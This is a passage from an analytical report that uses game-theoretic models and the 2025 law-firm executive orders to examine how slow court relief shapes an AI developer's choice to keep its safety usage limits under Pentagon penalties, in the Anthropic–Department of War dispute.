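Anthropic won on three of the four measures, but the remaining one still keeps Claude out of the Department's information systems and out of contractors' work on them. This designation may also affect business it does not cover. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that uses Claude only for civilian customers has to keep it separate from its military work and be able to prove it. Some will find it cheaper to use another model for everything. The advice does not show how many contractors have switched, but it suggests that a narrow designation could have some of the effect of the wider ban that Lin annulled.

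Parallel powers also lower a company's chance of escaping a penalty. Suppose it has a 70% chance of winning each of two cases. If the results were independent, its chance of winning both would be 49% (0.7 × 0.7). Cases about the same events are rarely independent, so the figure would probably lie between 49% and 70%. In Anthropic's cases, the two courts applied different definitions and judged the same officials' motives differently, which shows why the figure can fall well short of 70%.

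Whether the courts were late therefore depends on which government measure is at issue. If Lin's ruling stands, Anthropic was entitled to relief from the first three. It waited 34 days for the injunction that suspended them. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it was never entitled to relief from the section 4713 designation. If the full court or the Supreme Court disagrees, Anthropic will have spent many months under an unlawful exclusion with little prospect of compensation. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, reported in October that both rulings could face years of appeals.

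For other AI developers, the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law may matter more than how quickly courts rule, because Anthropic would still have lost in a faster court that applied the same reading. A developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks, and won't remove those limits when the Department asks, now risks being lawfully excluded no matter how honest it is about them.

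## How does delay change one company's decision to keep or drop a promise?

A company that receives an ultimatum usually has to answer before a court rules. It must guess whether it would win, how long a ruling would take and how much it would lose in the meantime. A small model illustrates how these guesses combine, using invented numbers that are not estimates of Anthropic's position.

### The cost of holding out

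Suppose a department tells an AI developer to drop a safety commitment or face an administrative penalty. The decision depends on these quantities, with money in millions of dollars:

- *L*: what the penalty costs the company each month
- *p*: the chance that a court stops the penalty
- *T*: the delay, in months, before the court does so
- *H*: how many months the penalty lasts if the company loses in court
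- *f*: the share of its monthly losses that the company gets back if it wins
- *F*: a loss on the first day that nobody ever makes good
- *B*: what keeping the promise is worth to the company

The expected cost of holding out, *K*, is:

*K* = *F* + *L* × [*p* × *T* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *H*]

The company keeps its promise if *B* is at least as large as *K*.

*B*, the hardest of these to measure, includes the staff a company would lose by giving in. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, a leading robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned in March after OpenAI reached its own deal with the Department of War, over the same two concerns that Anthropic had raised. *B* can also include conviction. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that giving up the two usage limits would erode its founding purpose.

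Let *L* be 100, *p* 70%, *H* 36 months (the usual maximum for a debarment) and *B* 1,400. Assume for now that there is no first-day loss and that the company gets nothing back if it wins. If relief comes after one month, *K* is 100 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 36), or 1,150, and the company holds out. If relief takes seven months, *K* is 1,570 and the company gives in. Each extra month of delay adds 70 to *K*, so the decision changes at about 4.6 months.

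Both delays are realistic. Anthropic waited 34 days for its injunction in San Francisco and almost seven months for a final ruling in Washington, which went against it. A monthly loss of $100 million is also within the range that Anthropic's finance chief forecast for 2026, although his figures were for lost revenue, which is larger than lost profit.

In this example, whether the court is fast or slow changes the decision only for a company that values its promise at between 1,150 and 1,570. A company that values its promise more keeps it in both cases, and one that values it less drops it however fast the court is.

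The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps *B* at 1,400.

| Change to the example | *K* if relief takes one month | *K* if relief takes seven months | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,150 | 1,570 | Holds at one month, gives in at seven |
| Winner gets back half its losses | 1,115 | 1,325 | Holds at both |
| Winner gets back all its losses | 1,080 | 1,080 | Holds at both |
| First-day loss of 500 | 1,650 | 2,070 | Gives in at both |
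| 60% chance of winning | 1,500 | 1,860 | Gives in at both |
| 80% chance of winning | 800 | 1,280 | Holds at both |

If a company that wins in court recovers all its losses, *K* is 1,080 however long the case takes. Delay matters in this model only because the government does not repay those losses, and sovereign immunity usually means it doesn't have to. Even partial repayment could be enough, since a company facing a seven-month wait would keep its promise if it could expect to recover about 35% of its losses. The software supplier in the earlier example, which lost $30 million, could count on about 7%, or 27% if it also proved bad faith.

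A large first-day loss has the opposite effect. With *F* at 500, *K* would be 1,580 even if a court acted instantly, so the company would give in. Some of Anthropic's losses were probably of this kind, since law firms began warning contractors within days. Even a correction may not undo such damage. According to S&P Global, when the government conceded in March that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings had no legal effect, Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that many readers of the post might still take it for a legal order. Nobody can tell how much of Anthropic's loss a faster court would have prevented, because customers rarely say whether they left on the first day or got tired of waiting.

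The company's chance of winning affects its decision more than most plausible delays do. When relief takes one month, lowering that chance from 70% to 60% raises *K* by 350, as much as five more months of delay would. The company needs about a 63% chance of winning to hold out when relief takes one month, and about 76% when it takes seven.

The D.C. Circuit's September ruling has probably lowered other developers' chance of defeating a section 4713 designation. If a developer puts that chance at only 30%, *K* is 2,550 even if relief comes after one month, and each further month of delay adds only 30. The full court could raise the chance again, and Morse expects it to take the case.

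The chance of winning and the delay also affect each other. A long case gives an agency time to repair its procedural errors, while a very short case gives the company less time to gather evidence against the agency's account.

### Running out of money

A company may want to hold out but be unable to afford it. If its reserves are smaller than *L* × *T*, it runs out of money before relief arrives, even if it is certain to win.

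Suppose a company has reserves of 500 and faces a seven-month wait for court relief. If it is sure to win, holding out costs 700, half of what its promise is worth, but its reserves run out after five months. The company could try to borrow. However, lenders can't count on a payout from the lawsuit because the government won't compensate the company for most of its losses, so they would have to believe that its customers will come back. A right to repayment would therefore help the company survive the wait as well as make the wait worthwhile.

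Uncertainty about the delay also endangers a poor company more than a rich one. Suppose relief is equally likely to take one month or seven. The expected cost is 1,360, the same as for a wait known to be four months, so a company with ample reserves holds out. A company with reserves of 500 can survive one month but not seven.

Anthropic could raise large sums from investors and had many customers outside government. A small supplier that earns most of its income from military contractors might have to drop its promise within weeks, and that decision would be weak evidence of how sincerely it had made the promise.

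### Holding out until the ruling

In practice, the company can keep its promise until the court rules and drop it only if it loses, rather than choosing once and for all as assumed so far. Waiting seven months costs 700 whatever the court decides, but it gives the company a 70% chance of keeping a promise worth 1,400, for an average value of 980. The company should therefore wait, although it would have dropped the promise at once if it had to commit to all 36 months.

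Under these assumptions, the company will wait up to 9.8 months for a ruling. Each month of delay now costs 100 instead of 70, because the company pays for the wait whether it wins or loses.

Being able to retreat later makes early resistance more attractive, but it weakens the promise, because the company will refuse the government's demand only until a court rules against it. Resisting first and retreating later also works only if the government would still lift the penalty after the company lost in court.

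### Would the government carry out the threat?

The government has its own calculation. Suppose it gains *g* for each month the penalty lasts, and pays *x* if it loses in court. It will carry out the threat if:

*g* × [*p* × *T* + (1 − *p*) × *H*] > *p* × *x*

The gain might be real security, if the supplier's product is dangerous, or influence over other suppliers. The harm from losing might include embarrassment and a precedent that limits what officials can do next time. Let *g* be 10 and *x* be 200.

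| | Relief after one month | Relief after seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Government's expected gain from the penalty | 115 | 157 |
| Government's expected cost from losing in court | 140 | 140 |
| Does it carry out the threat? | No | Yes |
| Company's expected cost of holding out | 1,150 | 1,570 |
| Does the company hold out? | Yes | No |

The government's decision also changes at 4.6 months, but only because of the numbers in the example. If its loss from a court defeat were 300 instead of 200, it would carry out the threat only if relief took more than about 14.6 months. In general, a slow court can make a threat more believable as well as more damaging to resist.

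If both sides know all these numbers, no penalty ever takes effect. With a one-month wait, the company knows the government is bluffing and ignores the threat, but with a seven-month wait, it gives in before the government has to act. Neither case leads to a lawsuit, so courts may never review the threats that work best.

The 2026 dispute reached court, so at least one of these assumptions did not fit it. Anthropic may have valued its promise more than what it stood to lose by holding out. If so, punishing it could still have been worthwhile for the government because of the effect on others. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded something close to this. It reasoned that a public example works by deterring third parties, who here were presumably other AI companies and defence contractors.

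On the D.C. Circuit's account, *g* was mostly the security benefit of removing an unreliable product, so the government would have had good reason to exclude Anthropic even if no other company was watching. The formula does not separate these motives, because a large *g* may come from either.

The model also doesn't show who in government would pay *x*, the cost of losing in court. Officials who order a penalty may have left office by the time a court annuls it, so they might give *x* little weight. If the government had to repay the company, *x* would grow with the delay. In the seven-month case, *x* would rise from 200 to 900 and the expected cost of losing from 140 to 630, far more than the expected gain of 157. But officials might still ignore that cost if another part of the government paid it.

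A government in this position benefits from delay, so it has some reason to prolong the case. The San Francisco record is only weak evidence that the Department did so, since Anthropic also agreed to pause the appeal.

### Who can afford to wait

The economist Ariel Rubinstein explained why losses from delay matter even when two sides negotiate without going to court. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. If one rejects an offer, both lose something by going another round.

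Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing $100, and each round costs Ann $10 and Bob $1. If Bob makes the first offer, he keeps the full $100. Whatever Ann hopes to get in the next round, she would accept $10 less now to avoid the wait, and Bob knows this. When both reason this way about every later round, Ann's share falls to nothing. If Ann makes the first offer, she must give Bob the $99 he would have after waiting one round, so she keeps $1.

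This extreme result depends on each round having a fixed cost. Rubinstein also considered people who value money less the later they get it. If both value it 10% less with each round of waiting, the person who makes the first offer gets about 53%. If the other person instead values it only 1% less each round, the first person's share falls to about 9%.

An administrative penalty changes how much delay hurts each side while negotiations continue. After 27 February, each week without a contract did more harm to Anthropic. Its obvious response was to stop supplying Claude, which would have made delay hurt the Department too, but Hegseth's order required the company to keep serving the Department for up to six months. In March, Anthropic pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that the Department was contradicting itself by demanding months more of Claude while forbidding other contractors to use it.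 Whatever its legal merits, the arrangement spared the Department much of the harm of waiting.

An early injunction stops the company's monthly losses, so the company can keep bargaining without having to accept the next offer. The injunction has this effect even if the judge later rules for the government.

In Rubinstein's model, each bargainer knows how much the other loses by waiting, and they agree in the first round, so the model describes bargaining power better than it explains why talks fail. The two sides also bargain over something they can divide. Anthropic would not trade away its two limits, though the months of draft clauses suggest some room to negotiate their wording.

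### Who depended on whom

Each side in the dispute had reason to fear that the other would exploit its dependence. Economists call this kind of exploitation a hold-up. One side makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, and the other then demands better terms.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printer that installs a press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, just enough to cover the printer's costs. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its payment to just over $3,500, because the only other interested publisher would pay $3,500. The printer then loses almost $2,000 a day that it needed to recover the cost of the press.

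If the first publisher can also scare off the second, the printer will accept anything above $2,500 a day, because the press costs $1,500 a day to run and could be sold for the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The first publisher can therefore take another $1,000 a day.

Some of Anthropic's investments were of this kind. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company went through 18 months of vetting to get its facility clearance. It also obtained the highest cloud security authorisations for unclassified government work and developed special models for national security customers. These investments were worth much less without government business, so the Department could demand new terms once Anthropic had paid for them. The ban on commercial dealings then threatened Anthropic's alternatives, just as the first publisher scared off the second. A court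 that suspends such a ban restores the company's alternatives, unless the customers have already signed with someone else.

The Department feared a hold-up too. In a podcast interview that Ma reported in March, Michael said Anthropic had asked Palantir, a software company that works with the military, whether American forces used Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called this a routine question. Michael took it as a warning that the software might refuse a task or stop working in the next operation and leave troops in danger. At the time, Claude was the only AI model approved for classified systems. Michael told Hegseth, and said the Department's leaders had a "whoa moment" when they saw how much they relied on one supplier.

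This is a serious concern, and it lies behind Thayer's objection to letting a vital supplier keep control over lawful uses. But in the usual hold-up, the exploiting side reopens the terms. Here the Department was asking to remove existing limits that Anthropic was defending. The Department could answer that no contract covers every situation, and that it worried about how Anthropic would interpret its limits during an unforeseen operation.

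A customer that fears depending on one supplier can find another. Ma reports that Michael turned to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and was trying to get Google's models approved for classified work. Michael said he wanted all of them on the same terms because he needed "redundancy". Using several suppliers would have reduced the Department's dependence on Anthropic without a designation.

New suppliers also made it easier for the Department to exclude Anthropic. In March, the military was still using Claude to help identify targets in the war with Iran, so an immediate cut-off would have hurt its operations. As other models replaced Claude, a cut-off became less disruptive. A company in a long lawsuit may therefore lose bargaining power even if its monthly losses stay the same.

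### Would giving in have ended the penalty?

A threat can change a company's behaviour only if the company expects to be better off by complying, so coercion needs an assurance as well as a threat. Schelling discussed this in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A guard who threatens to shoot an intruder for taking another step must also convince the intruder that stopping will prevent the shot, because an intruder who expects to be shot anyway has less reason to stop.

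The model can include this. Let *q* be the chance that the company suffers the same penalty even if it gives in. It now holds out if:

*B* ≥ (1 − *q*) × *K*

Even modest doubt about the government's assurance can cancel the effect of several months of delay. With a seven-month wait, *K* was 1,570 and the company gave in. But if there is an 11% chance that the penalty will come even if it gives in, giving in saves it only about 1,397 on average. That is slightly less than the 1,400 its promise is worth, so it keeps the promise.

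The evidence is mixed on how much assurance Anthropic had in February that accepting the Department's terms would prevent the penalties. Hegseth's conditional ultimatum implied that accepting "all lawful uses" by the deadline would be enough. But the government later said in court filings that it feared hidden changes to future models whatever the Department's contractual rights. In August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties simply by accepting the terms on 27 February.

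Lin's inference is reasonable, but the filing dates from months after the dispute, when trust had already collapsed. In February, officials might have taken acceptance as a sign that they could trust the company. The government also argued to Lin that the Department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without commenting publicly. That makes the refusal the cause of the exclusion, as the D.C. Circuit also held. On that view, accepting the term would probably have prevented it.

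The decision depended on what Amodei expected on 26 February, which neither ruling establishes. His refusal is consistent with doubt about the assurance, but the company may also have valued the promise so much that it would have refused anyway.

Once the bans began, Anthropic seemed to have less to gain by giving in. The President wrote that the government would not do business with the company again, and Hegseth called his decision final. Calling a penalty permanent makes it more frightening, but it also removes one reason to comply, which is the hope of having the penalty lifted.

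In an email of 4 March, however, Michael thanked Amodei for sending a draft quickly, said he had reviewed it with the Department's lawyers, and wrote that the two sides were "very close here". He appears to have attached new contract language, and he hoped it would work because he was "running out of time". Hegseth had signed the designations the day before, but Anthropic had not yet received them. Michael may have been trying to reach a deal before they were sent. If so, signing it might still have spared the company.

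Lin thought the record plausibly showed that officials would have made a quiet deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public, and she counted this as evidence of retaliation. A company deciding whether to sign such a deal also needs to know which penalties it would end. Michael could negotiate a contract, but Hegseth had signed the designations and the President had ordered the wider ban. Unless they also agreed to withdraw those measures, Anthropic could have signed and still been subject to them.

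The email is also weak evidence that the pressure was making Anthropic give up its limits. In an early March statement, Anthropic said the recent talks had covered ways to serve the Department while keeping its two exceptions, and a smooth transition if that proved impossible. The Department may instead have been making concessions, because it still needed Claude.

Semafor offered another explanation for the end of the talks. On the same Wednesday, The Information, a technology news site, published a leaked memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and criticised the President. According to Semafor's sources, the leak infuriated the administration and encouraged it to follow through with the designation. The leak cannot be why Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March, because the article came out a day later. It could be why the letters went out or why nobody finished the deal.

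If Semafor's sources are right, accepting the contract term might not have been enough, because officials were also reacting to what Amodei had told his staff. A company in that position cannot be sure which concession would end the penalty, so it has less reason to make any.

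## How does delay affect what outsiders believe and what rival companies do?

A company facing an ultimatum has some idea how much its promise is worth to it, but its customers, staff and rivals have to infer this from its actions. Suppose there are two types of company. A committed company always keeps its safety commitment, while an uncommitted one keeps it only if holding out leaves it better off than giving in, as in the single-company model. Outsiders can't see which type a company is, so the credibility of its promise depends on how likely they think it is to be committed. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) similarly defines reputation as the beliefs others hold about a player's unknown characteristics and use to predict its behaviour.

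### What a costly refusal tells outsiders

Employers often can't tell which workers are productive before hiring them. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed how education could sort workers even if it did not make them more productive. Suppose productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and the others are worth 1. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that level costs productive workers half as much as it costs the others.

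Suppose education costs less productive workers 1.5 and productive workers 0.75. The less productive workers end up with 0.5 if they study and 1 if they don't, so they don't study. Productive workers end up with 1.25 if they study, so they do. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive then proves correct.

This works only if the required level is neither too low nor too high. If reaching it cost less productive workers 0.8, everyone would study, and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma. If it cost less productive workers 2.4, productive workers would have to spend 1.2 to earn an extra 1, so nobody would study.

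Holding out against a penalty can separate committed companies from uncommitted ones in the same way, with a longer delay acting like a higher level of education. The penalty may take the same amount of money from both, but a committed company would lose more by giving in, so its net loss from holding out is smaller. Outsiders learn little if relief comes so quickly that nearly every company can hold out, and perhaps no company can if relief is very slow.

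Spence had in mind people who look for work too rarely to build a reputation. An AI company deals with many customers and officials who might ask it for exceptions, so an uncommitted company has a reason to pretend to be committed. In the model in Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), a weak player copies a strong one because a single concession would reveal its weakness, and every later opponent would take advantage. An uncommitted AI company might likewise refuse one demand to discourage later ones. The longer court relief takes, the more the company loses by keeping up the pretence.

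### Belief before and after a test

Suppose outsiders think that 30% of AI companies are committed and will always keep their safety promises under government pressure. If court relief is quick, 60% of the uncommitted companies also keep theirs, so before any test outsiders should give a promise a 72% chance of surviving (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6). If relief is slow, only 10% of the uncommitted companies do, and the chance falls to 37% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1).

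After a test, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a company that held is committed:

share of companies that are committed and hold ÷ share of all companies that hold

The chance is 0.3 ÷ 0.72, or 0.42, with quick relief and 0.3 ÷ 0.37, or 0.81, with slow relief. Slow relief therefore makes outsiders trust promises less before a test, but trust a company more once it has passed one.

Slow court relief lowers an untested company's credibility more than it raises a tested company's, because an uncommitted company that held firm once may do so again. If uncommitted companies decide afresh each time, a company that has passed one test has a 77% chance of passing a similar one when relief is quick and an 83% chance when it is slow. In this example, slow relief adds six percentage points to a tested company's credibility and takes 35 off an untested company's.

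Keeping a safety commitment when court relief is slow is a harder test than keeping it when relief is quick, and passing the harder test matters more if conditions later get worse. A company that kept its commitment when relief was quick has only about a 48% chance of keeping it when relief is slow, because more than half of the companies that pass the easier test are uncommitted.

Delay doesn't change the average belief about how many companies are committed, which stays at 30%. With slow relief, outsiders identify 63% of companies as uncommitted, compared with 28% when relief is quick. That information may help a customer choose a supplier, but it comes from companies breaking their promises.

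So far, committed companies have always held. The table shows what changes if a long delay breaks some of them too.

| Situation | Committed companies that hold | Uncommitted companies that hold | All companies that hold | Chance that a company that held is committed | Chance that a company that gave in is committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick relief | 100% | 60% | 72% | 42% | 0% |
| Slow relief | 100% | 10% | 37% | 81% | 0% |
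| Slow relief breaks half of the committed companies | 50% | 10% | 22% | 68% | 19% |
| Slow relief breaks nine in ten of them | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |

In the third case, holding out is still good evidence of commitment, but giving in no longer proves that a company was insincere. In the last case, outsiders learn nothing about commitment from the test. If fewer than one in six committed companies pass the slow test, passing it is weaker evidence than passing the quick one.

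The result could reverse if a company's ability to wait depends on its wealth. Suppose the committed companies are mostly small and only 10% of them survive, while 20% of the uncommitted ones can afford to hold out for publicity. A company that held out would then have only an 18% chance of being committed, lower than before the test. Spence's condition requires holding out to be easier for committed companies, but here it is easier for rich ones.

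Anthropic's refusal in February was a harder test of its commitment than the size of its contract suggests. The contract was small compared with the company's annual revenue, which Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) put at $14 billion, so even an uncommitted company might have given it up for the sake of its image. But the threat to Anthropic's other customers made refusal far more expensive.

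Publicity somewhat weakens Anthropic's refusal as evidence of commitment. Semafor described an outpouring of goodwill towards Anthropic from supporters in the technology industry, and an uncommitted company that foresaw this would have had more reason to refuse. The strength of the evidence also depends more on what Anthropic's leaders expected from the courts than on what the courts later did. If they were confident of an injunction within weeks, their refusal shows less commitment than if they feared years of exclusion.

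Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported OpenAI's position on 27 February, the day the bans on Anthropic began. A company with no commitment to those red lines could have said the same thing just as easily.

### Making an example of one supplier

Penalising one company can also change what the others believe about the government. Game theorists study this using the example of a chain store with branches in many towns. One town at a time, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens one, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both.

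In the last town, the chain has no rivals left to deter, so it will share the market. The rival in the second-to-last town can work out that a price war there would not deter the last rival, so it expects the chain to share there too. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town, so the chain never fights and every rival opens a shop. Yet a price war in the first town looks like a good way to deter rivals elsewhere. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) calls this disagreement between game theory and plausible behaviour disturbing.

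Kreps and Wilson showed that the result changes if rivals think there is even a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early rivals, because sharing a market even once would prove that it doesn't enjoy fighting. Rivals expect this and stay out. In one of Kreps and Wilson's examples, rivals who put that chance at one in a thousand stay out as long as more than ten towns remain.

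In the Anthropic dispute, the government corresponds to the chain and AI suppliers to the rivals. A supplier challenges the government by insisting on usage limits, and the government can accept them or impose a penalty that also disrupts its own work. Before the ultimatum, a senior Pentagon official told Axios that replacing Claude would be very painful and that "we are going to make sure they pay a price". OpenAI, Google and xAI were negotiating with the Department at the time. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that one person involved acknowledged the fight was a useful way to set the tone for those talks.

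Suppose four suppliers decide in turn whether to keep their limits or give in. Each would be 50 better off keeping its limits than giving in if the government didn't penalise it. A penalty would take away 100, leaving it 50 worse off than if it had given in. The last supplier will keep its limits unless it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the government gains directly from penalising suppliers. For the first supplier, the threshold is just over 6% (0.5⁴), because even a government that dislikes imposing penalties would impose one to influence the other three.

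Court relief changes this by reducing the supplier's loss. If a quick injunction cuts that loss from 100 to 60, the suspicion needed to deter the first supplier rises from about 6% to about 48% ((50 ÷ 60)⁴). If it cuts the loss to 40, the supplier keeps its limits even when a penalty is certain, because it still has a net gain of 10. Other suppliers may still believe that the government is willing to punish them, but they have less reason to give up their own limits.

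The government can deter other suppliers without intending to. If it excluded Anthropic only because it needed reliable software, it is like a chain store that actually gains from price wars, and other suppliers have as much reason to give in as if it had meant to deter them.

Milgrom and Roberts found that a reputation for fighting is more valuable the more often a firm can use it. A government that buys from thousands of companies therefore has more reason to build such a reputation than a customer with a single supplier. They also concluded that a firm with a credible threat will rarely have to carry it out. One harsh penalty might then be followed by years of agreements that look voluntary.

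The model fits the Department's earlier conduct less well. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, one concession permanently destroys a reputation for toughness, yet the Department had accepted Anthropic's limits for months in 2025. Suppliers may have treated Hegseth's January memorandum as a fresh start for the Department's reputation. Kreps and Wilson also admitted that reputation is powerful in their model partly because it is so easy to lose, and they suspected that a modeler could get almost any result by choosing the players' initial doubts cleverly.

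Some evidence from politics supports the basic idea. *Building Reputation* (Walter, 2006), a study of separatist movements between 1956 and 2002, found that governments were less likely to accommodate one movement if their countries had many ethnic groups and the land that might later be disputed was valuable. Later researchers have questioned how widely this pattern holds, and territorial conflicts differ in many ways from software contracts.

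Anthropic also had a reputation to protect. When both sides have one, Kreps and Wilson's model becomes a contest of endurance in which each keeps fighting at a loss, hoping the other will give in. The advantage goes to the side that would gain more from winning relative to what it loses by fighting another round. An injunction therefore shifts the advantage towards the supplier, much as it does in Rubinstein's bargaining model.

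### When a rival can take the contract

The Department could replace Claude only because other suppliers were available. If every supplier insisted on the same limits, the Department could not exclude them all without giving up the technology. Each supplier's decision whether to insist on those limits therefore depends on what it expects its rivals to do.

If two suppliers both keep their limits, the customer has to accept those limits, and each supplier gets a payoff of 3. If only one gives in, it gets 4 because it also wins the other's business, while the other gets 0 after a long penalty. If both give in, each gets 1, because neither gains an advantage and both have given up their promise. These payoffs measure only the suppliers' interests. The Pentagon told Axios that grey areas made such limits unworkable, so an outcome that suits both suppliers could still be bad for the military.

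| One supplier's choice | Its payoff if the rival holds | Its payoff if the rival gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Hold, with slow relief | 3 | 0 |
| Hold, with quick relief | 3 | 2 |
| Give in | 4 | 1 |

With slow relief, this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by giving in, no matter what the other does. A supplier that gives in gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival gives in. Both suppliers therefore give in and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held.

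Quick relief raises the payoff for a supplier that holds alone from 0 to 2. Holding is then the better choice if the rival gives in, though giving in is still better if the rival holds. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In the stable outcomes, one supplier holds and the other gives in. If neither knows what the other will do, each may hold half the time, and then both hold only a quarter of the time.

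Quick relief alone therefore does not make both suppliers hold. It matters most when a supplier is sure that its rival will give in. Anthropic was close to that position in February, when a source told Axios that xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" at every level of classification. A supplier facing such a rival would give in if relief were slow but hold if it were quick, although the customer could then still buy from the rival.

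Both suppliers will keep their commitments only if something also reduces the reward for giving in alone. Staff can reduce it by resigning or refusing to work on a project. In 2018 Google dropped Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after a damaging internal fight.

Suppose the expected trouble with staff lowers the payoff for yielding alone from 4 to 2.5. With quick relief, a supplier now does better by holding, regardless of what its rival does, so both hold. With slow relief, holding is better only if the rival also holds. This second case is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a hare if they doubt each other. With these numbers, a supplier holds only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will.

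In an open letter in late February, Google and OpenAI employees accused the Pentagon of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". They argued that this worked only while the companies did not know where the others stood, as Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported. They were describing something like a stag hunt, and their argument is correct if each supplier's best choice is to hold out once it trusts the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, a supplier would give in even if it knew its rival would hold out.

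The letter could also have discouraged managers from giving in by showing them how many employees objected. It had just over 200 signatures at first and later reached nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026). The signers were a small share of the two companies' workforces, though even a few hundred researchers may be hard to replace.

Officials' claims about other suppliers can also affect what a supplier does. In February a senior official told Axios that the administration was confident OpenAI and Google would accept its terms, while other sources said this was far from settled. In a stag hunt, a supplier that believed the official would have more reason to give in. In chicken, it would have more reason to hold out, because a lone holdout does better than a supplier that gives in alongside its rival. Quick relief could therefore make it harder for a government to play suppliers against each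 other.

Suppliers also deal with the same customer repeatedly. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010) examines how third parties can split a group in a stag hunt and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Repetition can help suppliers keep refusing together even when each would gain by giving in today, because if one gives in, the other can do the same in later rounds, and the first then loses the benefit of joint refusal.

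In the original example, a supplier that breaks ranks gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 3 every time. Holding together is worthwhile if each round matters to the suppliers at least a third as much as the one before. Quick relief raises that threshold to a half, because the supplier that broke ranks could then hold alone in later rounds and get 2 instead of 1, so its rival can punish it less. A court that protects lone holders can therefore make it harder for suppliers to hold together, if they had been doing so for fear of ending up alone.

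## What does evidence from outside AI show about slow relief?

A year before the dispute with Anthropic, President Trump put similar pressure on large American law firms. In March and April 2025 he issued executive orders against five of them. He suspended their security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and told agencies to review their government contracts. Government contractors also had to disclose any business they did with Perkins Coie, one of the five, so the order affected the firm's private clients much as Hegseth's post affected Anthropic's customers.

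Law firms promise to represent their clients fully, even when the government dislikes the client or the case. The President's orders against law firms tested that promise. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) found that the President had targeted Jenner & Block because of its causes, its clients and a lawyer it once employed. The administration also accused the firms of racial discrimination through their diversity programmes.

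Anthropic got an ultimatum that would have let it avoid a penalty by changing a contract term, but the firms did not. Much of what the President objected to was in the past. His order against WilmerHale cited Robert Mueller, who had investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) noted that Mueller had already retired from the firm.

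### Relief within a week

Four of the five firms sued, and each got a temporary restraining order within six days of the executive order against it.

| Firm | Executive order (2025) | Lawsuit | First relief | Days from order to relief | Final ruling | Days from order to final ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | 6 March | 11 March | 12 March | 6 | 2 May | 57 |
| Jenner & Block | 25 March | 28 March | 28 March | 3 | 23 May | 59 |
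| WilmerHale | 27 March | 28 March | 28 March | 1 | 27 May | 61 |
| Susman Godfrey | 9 April | 11 April | 15 April | 6 | 27 June | 79 |

Four judges decided the cases, and all held the orders unconstitutional. Anthropic waited 34 days for its injunction and 181 days for a final ruling in San Francisco. The law firms sued sooner, and their judges granted emergency relief before the government had built a full record.

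The early relief had gaps. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Beryl Howell's first order covered contracts, hiring and access to buildings, but not security clearances, which courts are reluctant to interfere with. The government suspended the clearances of two WilmerHale lawyers and one Jenner & Block lawyer while the firms' cases were pending. Only about 24 of Perkins Coie's roughly 2,500 employees held clearances that could be suspended.

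### The firms that made deals

Paul Weiss, the fifth firm, did not sue. The President issued his order against it on 14 March and withdrew it a week later, after the firm agreed to a deal. Eight other firms then made deals before he issued any order against them. All nine promised free legal work for causes the President supported.

| Date of deal (2025) | Firm | Value of free legal work promised |
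|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Paul Weiss | $40 million |
| 28 March | Skadden | $100 million |
| 1 April | Willkie Farr & Gallagher | $100 million |
| 2 April | Milbank | $100 million |
| 11 April | Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, A&O Shearman, Simpson Thacher | $125 million each |
| 11 April | Cadwalader | $100 million |

The total was $940 million. Paul Weiss also agreed to end its diversity policies. The White House said the firm had acknowledged wrongdoing by Mark Pomerantz, a former partner who had helped investigate Trump in New York. Pomerantz denied doing anything wrong.

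Slow courts don't explain these deals well. Paul Weiss settled eight days after Judge Howell had blocked much of a nearly identical order. Skadden's deal became public on the day two more firms won emergency relief. By 11 April, when five firms settled together, judges had granted protection to every firm whose request they had ruled on. In the basic example of the single-company model, a six-day wait accounts for little more than 1% of the expected cost of holding out.

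### Did clients leave too quickly for a court to help?

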